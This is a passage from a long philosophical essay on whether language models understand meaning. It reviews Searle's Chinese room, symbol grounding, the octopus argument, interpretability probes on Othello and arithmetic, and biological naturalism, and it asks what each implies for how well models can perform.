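People expect a system without understanding to fall short partly because they picture it looking up stored answers, which would be impossible even for messages of twenty tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, sequences of 100 tokens (roughly 75 English words). Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 sensible messages.

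Training can't have covered them either. A training set of 30 trillion tokens contains at most 3 × 10^13 different stretches of 100 tokens, since each stretch has to start at one of those tokens. That is about 3 in every 10^87 of the sensible messages. Training covers common requests much better because people repeat them, but a long message about someone's particular situation is almost always new.

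The model is too small to store all its training text. Thirty trillion tokens take up about 90 terabytes. If the model has 100 billion parameters of two bytes each, they take up 0.2 terabytes, 450 times less. It can memorise some passages, but to answer well in general it needs rules that also work for messages nobody has sent before.

Philosophy Bear thinks an internal model of the world matters for understanding as well as for performance, and credits the idea to the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. On this view, a room that used such a model to answer would understand Chinese, but a lookup table would not. The parts of an internal model correspond to things in the world and are related to one another as those things are, as in a computer simulation of the weather. Philosophy Bear cites a 2021 study, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, in which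 the language model GPT-2 received chess games as written lists of moves and learned to track where the pieces were. Most long chess games are new, so tracking the board is a much better way to find a legal move than matching the game against old ones.

A reader commenting on Philosophy Bear's essay objects that the table doesn't have to fit into our universe, because a thought experiment can be set in any universe. That is a good defence of the thought experiment, because if a table could give all the right answers without understanding them, then right answers don't logically guarantee understanding. But a forecast is about machines that people can build in this universe, and a machine like that must have general rules if it answers new questions well. The counting doesn't show how general those rules are, and a model could have excellent rules for restaurants but poor ones for chemistry.

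### Evolution and training

People understand and perform well, so it is natural to think that they perform well because they understand. Evolution gives this idea some support. Natural selection can favour a trait only through its effects, and a mind affects survival mostly through behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point with zombies, which are imagined to behave exactly like people but have no conscious experience. Predators, mates and fellow tribe members could not tell zombies from people who understood, so selection could not have favoured people over zombies. Understanding in Searle's sense therefore either had a function because it affected what our ancestors did, or exists only as a by-product of something else.

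The fact that flexible behaviour came with understanding in our case is weak evidence that nothing else could produce it. If understanding has a function, a critic could say that language models lack whatever performs that function in us. But evolution finds one workable solution among the materials at hand, and there may be others. Airliners, for example, fly without flapping their wings.

Training also depends on behaviour. Pretraining rewards good predictions and reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring answers, and neither tests for understanding inside the model. Wright told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that training is a kind of evolution, because it tries out strengths for the connections between artificial neurons and keeps those that improve predictions.

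Finite Ape's *The God Test*, a review of Wright's book of that name, rejects the comparison between training and natural selection. Natural selection chooses among variants that already exist in a population. Training has no population or offspring. It uses the error to calculate which way to change each parameter. Wright partly agrees. He told Mounk that the changes are not random and that the process resembles evolution as Lamarck imagined it.

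The reviewer is right about the mechanism, but the argument about performance requires only that both processes reward behaviour. If an internal structure would improve a model's answers and a transformer can contain it, training tends to build it, although training may instead produce a shortcut that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. If the structure would make no difference to the answers, its absence does not harm performance. To show that scaled transformers must fall short, a critic needs to find something that improves performance, that a transformer cannot acquire and that nothing else can replace. Arguments about living tissue and brain structure are attempts to identify such a thing.

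### Robert Wright's case against Searle

Wright thinks language models have refuted Searle outright. He was already saying so in February 2024, when he discussed the argument with Marcus. New Savanna (2024) lists the topics of their conversation, which include whether a model's internal map of words has anything to do with meaning or the real world. On the podcast with Rozenshtein in June 2026, Wright said that models which handle images as well as text had "finished it off once and for all".

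Wright (2026), in *The God Test*, disputes Searle's statement that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics". He uses a small example to explain how a language model represents meaning. On a graph with deadliness on one axis and speed on the other, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The distance from the rattlesnake to the scorpion is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and the distance to the tiger is √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3. Judged by deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake is therefore more like a scorpion than like a tiger.

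A language model places words in a space with thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to end up close together, although nobody tells the model what the words mean. Wright describes a 1986 experiment in which Geoffrey Hinton gave a network of only ninety artificial neurons information about family trees. The network learned to separate words like "niece" and "sister" from words like "nephew" and "brother" without being told about gender.

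A map like this might relate words only to one another. Wright answers that many models now connect words to things as well. Someone can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is and get the right answer. NonZero contrasts this with Searle's room, where the manuals contain only rules for turning one string of meaningless symbols into another.

Wright's conclusion depends on how he defines understanding. For him, a system understands to the extent that it processes information with structures that do the same job as those behind understanding in the human brain. He thinks language models have some of these structures and lack others. He leaves consciousness out because nobody can check whether a machine has it. Searle doesn't make consciousness a condition of understanding either, but his 1980 paper does mention it, contrary to Wright's claim, when he allows that other kinds of chemistry might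 produce it.

A defender of Searle can reasonably reply that Searle let the man use any program, including one full of vectors, and that Schank's scripts already represented what people know about restaurants. The man could calculate that (8, 3) is closer to (5, 2) than to (10, 10) without learning that any of these points stood for an animal. The labels on the axes came from Wright. Searle distinguishes the original intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of written sentences, which are about something only because people interpret them that way. He would say that the model's vectors have only the derived kind.

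The same reply applies to adding a camera. If a tape in the room printed the digits from a video camera, the man would have more symbols to process but still wouldn't know that they came from an apple. Catholic World Report's *Syntax, Semantics, Soul* (2026) applies this reasoning to current models. It accepts that billions of parameters have replaced the English instructions, but says the result is "still only a rulebook". Mind Matters (2024), replying to Wright, adds that the basic mechanism behind language models isn't new.

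Finite Ape also disputes Wright's suggestion that the models stumbled on meaning by themselves. Linguists proposed in the 1950s that the words around a word reveal its meaning, and researchers later built systems to turn patterns of word use into vectors. This history makes the models' success less surprising, but they still have a map of word meanings.

Wright has not refuted Searle, because Searle would reject his definition of understanding. If doing the same job as a brain were enough, Searle would have had to accept that the simulated brain made of water pipes understands. Wright's case is stronger on performance, because the defence of Searle is consistent with the map working. A model that uses the map to tell a man with lime on his hand to brush off the powder gives the same advice whether the numbers mean something to the model or only to the people who study it.

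## Whether a system trained on text can learn what words mean

Wright's map puts "rattlesnake" near "scorpion", but someone could know every distance between words on it without knowing what either animal is. Cognitive scientists call the problem of connecting words to things the symbol-grounding problem. Some critics conclude that words mean nothing to a model trained only on text. Some also conclude that such a model will fail at certain tasks, and this second conclusion is the one that matters for forecasting.

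### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. You look up the word for zebra and find the characters for "horse" and "stripes", then look those up and find more characters. Someone who speaks another language might eventually work out what the words mean, as codebreakers do with ancient languages, because they know a lot about the world and what people write about. Harnad thinks that someone with no first language never could, even with the whole of Chinese literature to study, and that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in much the same position.

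Harnad's solution starts with the senses. A child who sees many horses learns which features distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. If she has learned "stripes" in the same way, she can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra she sees. So people can learn most words from other words, as long as some words connect to the senses. He suggested that neural networks could learn the distinguishing features.

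He did not claim that ungrounded programs must perform badly. In a footnote, he said that grounding is a problem for people who model minds, not for AI in general. If symbols alone produced all the performance engineers wanted, nobody would need them to mean anything to the machine. But he also thought grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### The octopus argument

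Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller apply the problem to language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use "form" for the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to get across. To understand "Open the window!" is to work out what the speaker wants, and that involves a real window. Their argument runs:

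1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not contain enough information to learn the relation.

Therefore a model trained only on text does not learn meaning.

Nothing so far predicts a failure at any task. For that they need another premise:

4. Some tasks require the relation, because people keep saying new things about a changing world.

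Therefore a model trained only on text will eventually fail at some of those tasks.

"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

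The octopus handles small talk well because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied, even though the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail at this task. When they put a similar plea to GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!", which was no help with making a weapon.

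Bender and Koller make similar predictions about two other systems. A model trained on Java programs, without seeing their inputs and outputs, could not execute a program. A model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests seem unfair, but say that this is the point, because the training data lacks what the tests require.

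The third premise is weakest in the bear example. The octopus has overheard only two people chatting, while a large training set includes survival guides, accounts of bear attacks and explanations of how to sharpen a stick. To advise A, the octopus needs to know how sticks, points and bears affect one another, which people have written a lot about, but it doesn't need to be able to pick a stick out of a pile. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a system with general rules doesn't need to memorise responses, so their reply works only if those rules can't be learned from text alone.

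Machine translation is a difficult case for Bender and Koller's argument. By 2018 researchers had built translation systems from separate bodies of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as ones trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. But if so, we can't infer that a system will translate poorly just because it hasn't learned what words mean.

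They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it, and infants can learn to distinguish Mandarin sounds by interacting with a person but not from television or radio. Although this is good evidence about children, it is weak evidence about models, which can learn to write fluent German from text without pictures or social interaction.

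Some failures do fit the argument. In one test of whether a model can keep track of people's beliefs, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what she thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 passed tests like this. In 2023 Ullman changed them in simple ways, for example by making the bag transparent, and the model often answered as if the person would still be fooled. Keller and Eisenmann report a 2025 analysis that traced many such errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world. The models had learned about transparent bags only from text, and did not infer that people can see what is inside. Spelling this out fixed many of the errors, so a little more text filled many of the gaps left by learning only from text.

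### Cameras, limbs and other speakers

Supporters of the robot reply to Searle accept that a computer shut in a room cannot know what "hamburger" means, but argue that with cameras, wheels and arms it could learn as a child does, by seeing and handling hamburgers. Searle answers that a camera only gives the man in the room more symbols, and the same answer covers limbs. In the passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he imagines himself in a room inside the robot, handing out symbols without knowing that some of them work the motors.

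The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running the right program is not enough, but thought that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs about it. A man passing symbols inside the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection, but this does not show that every connection would fail. Fodor's reply is incomplete because he could not say which connections are the right ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Crane adds that if Searle memorised the rules and began to act in the world of Chinese people, he would probably soon realise what the symbols meant. Crane accepts that thinking would then involve more than manipulating symbols.

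Other people might also provide the right connection. Nobody alive has met the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, yet we can talk about him. On Saul Kripke's theory, "Peano" refers to Peano because an unbroken chain of uses connects our use of the name to him. Someone whose only information about Peano is a false sentence in an article can repeat it and still be talking about him.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. A model may receive only text, but people wrote that text, often about real things, so its words have histories that lead back to those things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that these histories may be enough for the model's words to refer. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history does not generally explain what it refers to. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential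 capacity of language models*, object as internalists, who look for meaning in the speaker's mind rather than in links to the outside world.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer, this tells us little about how well the model performs, because referring to something takes so little knowledge of it. Someone who has heard of Peano once can refer to him but cannot answer questions about his work, and a model could refer to bears and give terrible advice about them. The theory, if true, refutes the claim that a model's words are about nothing, but it does not show that the octopus could help someone facing a bear.

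David Chalmers argues that a being that had never sensed anything could still think, for example about mathematics. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself rule out thought, although a being that can think about numbers might still not know what red looks like.

### Reading a board or a location from activations

Researchers can also look inside models to see what they have learned from text. As a transformer processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out whether these numbers contain a particular fact, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the fact from them.

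A linear probe calculates the score w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is −1, activations of (3, 2) give a score of 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, and activations of (1, 2) give 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. Researchers read a positive score as "true" and a negative score as "false". They choose the weights using labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. To read a location, they can train one probe to estimate latitude and another to estimate longitude. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite a 2024 study that found latitude and longitude in the activations of the language model Llama-2.

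A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the output changes to match.

In the classic experiments, from 2023, Li and colleagues trained a model based on GPT-2 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as E3 and D3, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, which is difficult because a player captures discs by trapping them, and one move can change the colour of discs in several directions. To rule out memorisation, the researchers withheld from training every game that began with a particular move, a quarter of the game tree. The model still produced legal moves in those games.

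Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. Probes that were themselves small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a sceptic could say that information this hard to extract is not really a representation of the board, just as a climate simulation contains jet streams in some form without understanding them. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could read every square almost perfectly if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

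Both teams also edited the board represented in the model's activations. Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour, and Nanda and colleagues erased a disc. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was using its internal board to choose moves.

These results count against the premise that form contains too little information to learn about anything else. The model was trained only on the names of moves, yet it recovered the positions they produced. But it could not have learned that Othello uses discs on a board, since any game with the same structure would have produced the same lists of moves. Othello is also a small, closed world with no hidden information, and Beckmann and Queloz warn against assuming that a model could track the wider world as well. The model also seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near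 the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough.

Researchers have since studied larger and more general models. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard trained several newer language models on Othello and found that they formed similar internal representations of the board despite their different designs. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, which they called a feature, that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what physical form it had, it answered that it was the bridge. In 2025 another team reported a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions of eyes, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes.

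Researchers at Anthropic have also traced circuits, groups of components that work together on a task, in models from the Claude 3.5 family. The models use some of these circuits to plan the structure of a poem or produce a medical diagnosis. The method for finding features is disputed because it can split one feature into several or pick up statistical artefacts. In 2025 and 2026, philosophers proposed a stricter standard, under which a feature represents something only if it helps to cause the model's behaviour and explains why that behaviour succeeds. A probe alone cannot show this, so evidence from the interventions matters.

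### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use these findings to replace the yes-or-no question of whether models understand with a distinction between three grades of understanding. They start from a view common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects connect.

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. The evidence includes the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.
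- State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and can keep track of changes. A model that links Michael Jordan to basketball has a simple form of it, and the Othello model, which updates its board after each move, has a more demanding one.
- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them.

The best evidence that a model can learn a principle comes from a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on sums in which the numbers wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. The model soon got all its training sums right and most others wrong, as expected if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

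The researchers found that the model had learned to treat numbers as rotations. If a full circle is 113 steps, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is a turn of about 175.2 degrees and 71 a turn of about 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is a full circle plus 41.4 degrees, or 13 steps. The model scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point. The right answer scores 1, but an answer one step off scores 0.998, which is too close to separate reliably. The model therefore does the same calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

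The researchers also disabled parts of the network at different stages of training, and found that the rotation circuit had formed before the jump in accuracy. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers. It did not occur without a penalty for large weights, which pushes the network towards simpler solutions.

Beckmann and Queloz partly answer the complaint that features mean something only to the people who study them, a complaint Searle would share. On some theories, an internal state represents a particular bridge if that is its function, and training can give it that function by selecting it for its effects. Activating it for another bridge would then be a mistake by the model's own standard. Searle could reject those theories. The grades of understanding are still useful for forecasting because they predict performance. For example, a model with the rotation circuit can do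 new sums that a model relying on memorised sums gets wrong.

### The evidence for narrow heuristics

Large models often solve problems with many partial methods at once. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 using several mechanisms in parallel, rather than adding the columns and carrying a one as children learn to do at school. One mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92, another determines that it ends in 95, and a third determines that it ends in 5. A number with those endings could be 95, 195, 295 and so on, but only 95 is close to the estimate.

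This is more than memorising sums, since the same mechanisms work for many pairs of numbers. But none of them is a general method for addition, and we cannot tell from a correct answer which methods produced it. The Othello model has shortcuts too. It contains rules that apply only when someone plays a particular square with certain neighbours occupied, and neurons that track how far the game has gone and make moves that are common at that stage more likely.

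Shortcuts can also override a better method. Researchers studying syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, found a circuit that handles their logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible can outweigh it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid argument about apples being fruit.

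Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary in expertise and mostly work alone. Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated some of the members by identifying the weights that matter for only a few inputs and removing them. The model became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text in front of it. So at least some of its general abilities do not depend on recitation.

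People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them and at looking for a few principles that explain many facts. Because models use shortcuts, we should not infer from a model's success on familiar problems that it will succeed on unusual ones. But the shortcuts do not show that it must fail, because a large enough collection of partial methods may cover the cases that matter, and training can also replace memorised answers with a general rule.

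### What images, video and action change

Keller and Eisenmann note that many leading models also process images, sound and video. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sometimes uses "LLM" for any large transformer that processes language, images, computer code or commands to tools.

Bender and Koller's argument, as it stands, does not apply to models that also learn from photographs or from running programs. They defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and accepted that a system might learn meaning from text combined with photographs or other evidence of what speakers intend. Training on captioned photographs supplies the connection between "dog" and dogs that was missing from their photograph test, and a model that writes programs, runs them and learns from the results gets the inputs and outputs that were missing from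 their Java test.

It is less clear whether post-training on text alone makes a difference. Schüle (2024) argues in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that training a model to follow guidelines mostly controls its output and leaves its grasp of meaning largely unchanged, because earlier GPT models had similar abilities without such training. That argument is weaker for training in which a model acts and observes the results.

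Training on images also provides much of what Harnad wanted, since a network can learn which features of a picture go with the word "horse". But he thought that connecting a camera to a finished symbol system would not be enough, because most of the problem is learning to identify the things its symbols refer to. His full test also requires a machine to handle the things it talks about, so passing it would take robot control and physical skill.

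Bender and Koller's evidence about children suggests that even video might not be enough, since the Dutch children saw pictures as well as hearing speech. If that evidence applies to machines, a model needs to interact. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. A model that edits files and reads the error messages already does this in a limited environment, though it still can't handle physical objects.

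If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a camera gives a model a more direct link to the world its words already referred to. In Searle's view, a camera adds nothing to the model's understanding, but it could still improve performance. Any improvement should be easiest to find in cases like the transparent bag, where people rarely write down what anyone can see.

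## Whether a mind requires biological material

Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought brains understand because of their physics and chemistry. On his view, to understand, transformers would need living tissue or something else that can produce the same effect.

### Searle's causal powers

Searle starts from two premises:

1. Certain processes in the brain are enough to produce intentionality, the property of being about something.
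2. Running a program is never enough by itself.

Searle infers that brains don't produce intentionality merely by running programs, and that building a mind requires duplicating the brain's causal powers. In his view, a program has almost no such powers, because nearly all the effects of running it come from the hardware, and almost anything can serve as hardware. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum explained how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, which Searle considers the wrong kind of stuff to have thoughts.

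Searle's requirement that a system duplicate the brain's causal powers does not specify neurons, and he calls it a trivial consequence of his first premise. Similarly, if a petrol engine can pull a caravan, anything else that pulls it must match the engine's power to do so, but need not burn petrol.

Searle accepts that a mind might not require biological material. He thinks only research can settle the question, just as only research can show whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's. Martians might think with brains made of other material, and he says an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would certainly think. Some critics replied that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes a mind needs. Searle did not dispute this, but he said these critics had given up the claim he was attacking, that mental processes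 are computations.

His view is hard to apply because he doesn't say which properties of the brain produce understanding, so nobody can check whether a chip has them. Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, tries to supply the missing detail. He argues that anything with the same causal powers as a brain will have the same mental states, and that the parts of a brain interact through electrochemical signals. He concludes that an artificial brain will have our mental states only if its parts interact electrically in a similar way. This doesn't follow, because his premises make the brain's causal powers sufficient for our mental states but not necessary. A system with quite different powers might have a mind too.

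### Functionalism and multiple realisability

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to doorstops, since anything that holds a door open is a doorstop. A functionalist might say that pain is the state that injury usually causes and that makes us wince, protect the injured part and want the feeling to stop. If so, an extraterrestrial without neurons could be in pain. Philosophers call the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state multiple realisability. Computational functionalists add that a mental state's role is computational, so a computer with the right program could have a mind.

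Multiple realisability means that more than one material can do the same job, not that any material can. A brick or a rubber wedge can hold a door open, but a soap bubble can't. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) warn that evidence for multiple realisability is not by itself evidence that the material is irrelevant.

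Searle objects that if the mind is a program, and a program doesn't depend on any particular machine, then the mind doesn't depend on the brain. He calls this a form of dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are distinct. Functionalists can answer that something physical still has to carry out the mind's functions, just as a doorstop has to be made of some material, whether wood or brass.

Other critics looked for systems that have the right organisation but seem plainly mindless. In 1974 Lawrence Davis described a giant robot run by people in offices who communicate by telephone. If their calls play the roles that a functionalist theory assigns to pain, the theory implies that the robot is in pain. Most people find that hard to believe. David Cole reversed the example by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that they jointly produce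 someone who understands English. They would be wrong, and our disbelief about the robot may be no more reliable than theirs.

### Simulating a brain and replacing it

Defenders of the brain-simulator reply argue that a program would understand Chinese if it matched a Chinese speaker's brain at every synapse. Searle finds this an odd argument for supporters of strong AI, who had promised to explain the mind without studying the brain. He imagines water pipes connected like the synapses, and argues that they would reproduce what he calls the "formal shadow" of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding. A functionalist can reply that Searle has assumed the pipes don't understand, which is the point in dispute.

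In another thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips, each of which gives the same outputs as the old neuron for every possible input. This case is harder for Searle because it begins with someone who certainly has a mind. After the first replacement, the neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves as before. The same holds for every later replacement, so the person's behaviour is still unchanged when the whole brain is silicon.

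If surgeons gradually replaced a person's neurons with chips that pass on the same signals, her behaviour would stay the same. Functionalists conclude that her mind would too, since otherwise her experience would fade or vanish while she went on describing it in the same words. Ned Block replies that this begs the question, because if experience depends on the material, replacing the material will change it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who reports Block's objection in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), adds that she might not notice, since experience can change without our experiencing the change. The chips are defined as passing on the same signals, which guarantees the same behaviour but not the same experience.

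Searle himself could accept that the person keeps her mind. Whitmer thinks he would, because the chips preserve the causal relations between the neurons, and quotes him as saying that whether silicon could duplicate the basis of intentionality is a testable empirical question. But Searle would deny that a program simulating all those chips had a mind, even if it behaved identically. It is difficult to see how the question about silicon could be tested, because the person would say she understood Chinese, and behave as if she did, whether or not she did.

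Others deny that her behaviour would stay the same. Seth cites the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who argue that no chip could match a neuron in every situation. Neurons respond to other things besides the spikes they receive, such as chemicals that diffuse through cell membranes. If they are right, replacing neurons with chips might well impair her abilities. But this wouldn't show that a transformer can't do the same tasks, because a transformer doesn't copy a brain part by part and could use another method.

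### Seth, Brette and Weinberger

Seth uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. In his account, the brain continually predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they turn out wrong. Some of the signals come from inside the body, and predicting them helps keep quantities such as blood pressure within safe limits. He thinks emotions depend on these predictions, which would explain why emotions feel good or bad. Each neuron also keeps itself alive by constantly rebuilding the material it is made of, and a computer does nothing like that. Engineers design computers so that the same software runs on different hardware, but Seth doesn't think a brain's activity can be separated from its physical makeup in this way.

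Seth offers this as a reason to doubt that current AI could become conscious, but allows that life based on something other than carbon might be conscious too. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes the approach but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) adds that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still do a similar job. Seth has good evidence that experience and bodily regulation are closely linked in people, but it is much weaker evidence that one cannot exist without the other.

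Seth's claim is about consciousness. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) he writes that today's AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways and will surely get smarter.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026) that the brain is not literally a computer, because nobody can program it. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of simple on-off units can carry out any logical operation. For example, a unit with two inputs computes "and" if it switches on only when both inputs are on, and "or" if one is enough. But someone has to choose which rule the unit follows. In a brain, no outside user sets the strengths of the synapses, which change through the brain's own processes. Evolution doesn't set them either, because the genome contains no map of the brain's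 connections. Brette points out that a heap of transistors is not a computer, even though it too could compute anything if someone wired it suitably.

Brette's argument that brains are not computers does not show any limit on what computers can do. A person doing long division is not a pocket calculator, but both can find the answer. His argument does count against one reason for optimism about AI, that computers must be able to do whatever brains do because brains are computers. An optimist who accepts his argument needs another reason, such as evidence that computers can do the tasks in question.

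David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard, thinks language models lack a living body with something at stake. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức describes his essay for the MIT Press Reader, which draws on Martin Heidegger's 1927 book *Being and Time*. We see things in terms of our purposes, so an empty jar can be a cup to one person and a flowerpot to another. Hunger makes us look for food and pain makes us avoid danger, but a chatbot can describe hunger without ever feeling it.

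This claim is about consciousness and about meaning, in the sense of what matters to someone. Weinberger says the issue is not how intelligent the machines are. An adviser with nothing at stake can still give good advice. A doctor who has never burned herself can treat a burn, and a model can suggest the jar to a thirsty person without being thirsty.

### When a simulation is the real thing

Searle points out that a simulated fire won't burn down the neighbourhood and a simulated rainstorm won't leave anyone drenched. He asks why a simulation of understanding would understand anything.

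Chandaria and colleagues answer with the example of a simulated desktop calculator. When someone types 2 + 2 and the program displays 4, it has really done the sum. Digital money is also real money, though a simulated tikka masala is not a meal. To explain the difference, they use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: what a system does, such as sorting a list of names; the method it uses, since there are several ways to sort a list; and the physical system that carries it out, such as a laptop or a person with index cards. A simulation can keep the task and the method while changing the physical system. That is enough for a sum, but a storm also needs water. We therefore can't use the slogan that a simulation is not the real thing to decide whether a computer could have a mind unless we already know which level minds depend on.

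We can apply the same test to particular mental activities, such as proving theorems. A proof is valid if each step follows from what came before, whoever or whatever wrote it. So a simulated mathematician who produces a valid proof has produced a real one, and the theorems that AI systems have proved are as true as any others.

If a program works out that the 9.40 train arrives after the ferry leaves and recommends the 8.40, a traveller can use that plan. A simulated train can't carry the traveller, but if engineers connect the program to the controls of a real train, that train can take passengers to the ferry. The brain also moves things by sending signals, in its case to muscles, so for practical purposes it is more like the train's controls than the train.

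Pain is the hard case because behavior doesn't settle whether a machine feels it. A program can make a robot pull its hand away from a flame and protect the hand afterwards, but the robot may not feel anything. According to Seth, a simulation of the brain would be guaranteed to feel pain only if computation is enough for consciousness. Some people answer that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth replies that this answer assumes the simulated person feels something.

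Someone who thinks a mind requires biological material can also dispute the easier cases. Searle says that his adding machine can calculate but has no intentionality, and that a computer which prints "4" has no idea that it means four. He could say the same of a program that proves a theorem, and credit the meaning of the proof to the people who read it, but those people would still have a proof they lacked before.

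Another possible reply is that a simulated brain would be too inaccurate. Digital computers can often only approximate continuous processes, and in chaotic systems small errors grow quickly. A simulated brain might soon have different thoughts from the original, just as a simulated storm soon takes a different path from the real one. That would matter to someone who hoped to survive as a computer program, but it matters less for performance, because good medical advice doesn't have to be the advice one particular doctor would have given.

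### What the argument implies for performance

If Searle and Seth are right, a transformer running on ordinary chips understands nothing in Searle's sense and feels nothing, but it could still do any cognitive task that people do. As Lundh (2026) recounts in *“Being You. A New Science of Consciousness” by Anil Seth*, Seth's book opens with a scientist offering to replace your brain with a machine that is its equal in every way. Nobody could tell the difference from outside, but the scientist can't promise that you would still be conscious. The offer is troubling only because the machine could perform as well as you do without having any experience.

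Seth raises the possibility, without endorsing it, that some forms of intelligence need living tissue. He says a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may count as intelligent, because intelligence is about doing. But some processes might resist simulation, and he cites the biologist Michael Levin, who argues that living material gives access to distinctive abilities. Levin's group has found that human windpipe cells, which normally stay in place, can assemble themselves into tiny bodies that move around. This surprising ability is not evidence that some kind of human reasoning requires living cells.

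Chandaria and colleagues describe evidence from evolution that Block has proposed. Comb jellies, which may have been the first animals, have at least one life stage in which their nervous system is entirely electrical, except for chemical connections where it meets the environment. In most other animals with nervous systems, neurons also signal to one another with chemicals, and all the strong candidates for consciousness are in that group. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that something about chemical signalling may be necessary for consciousness, or at least for the complex cognition from which it emerges. This is very little evidence, since comb jellies are a single branch of the animal kingdom and differ from us in many other ways. Digital computers also already prove difficult theorems without chemical signalling, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that complex cognition in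 general requires it.

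## Differences between brains and transformers, and whether they limit what can be computed

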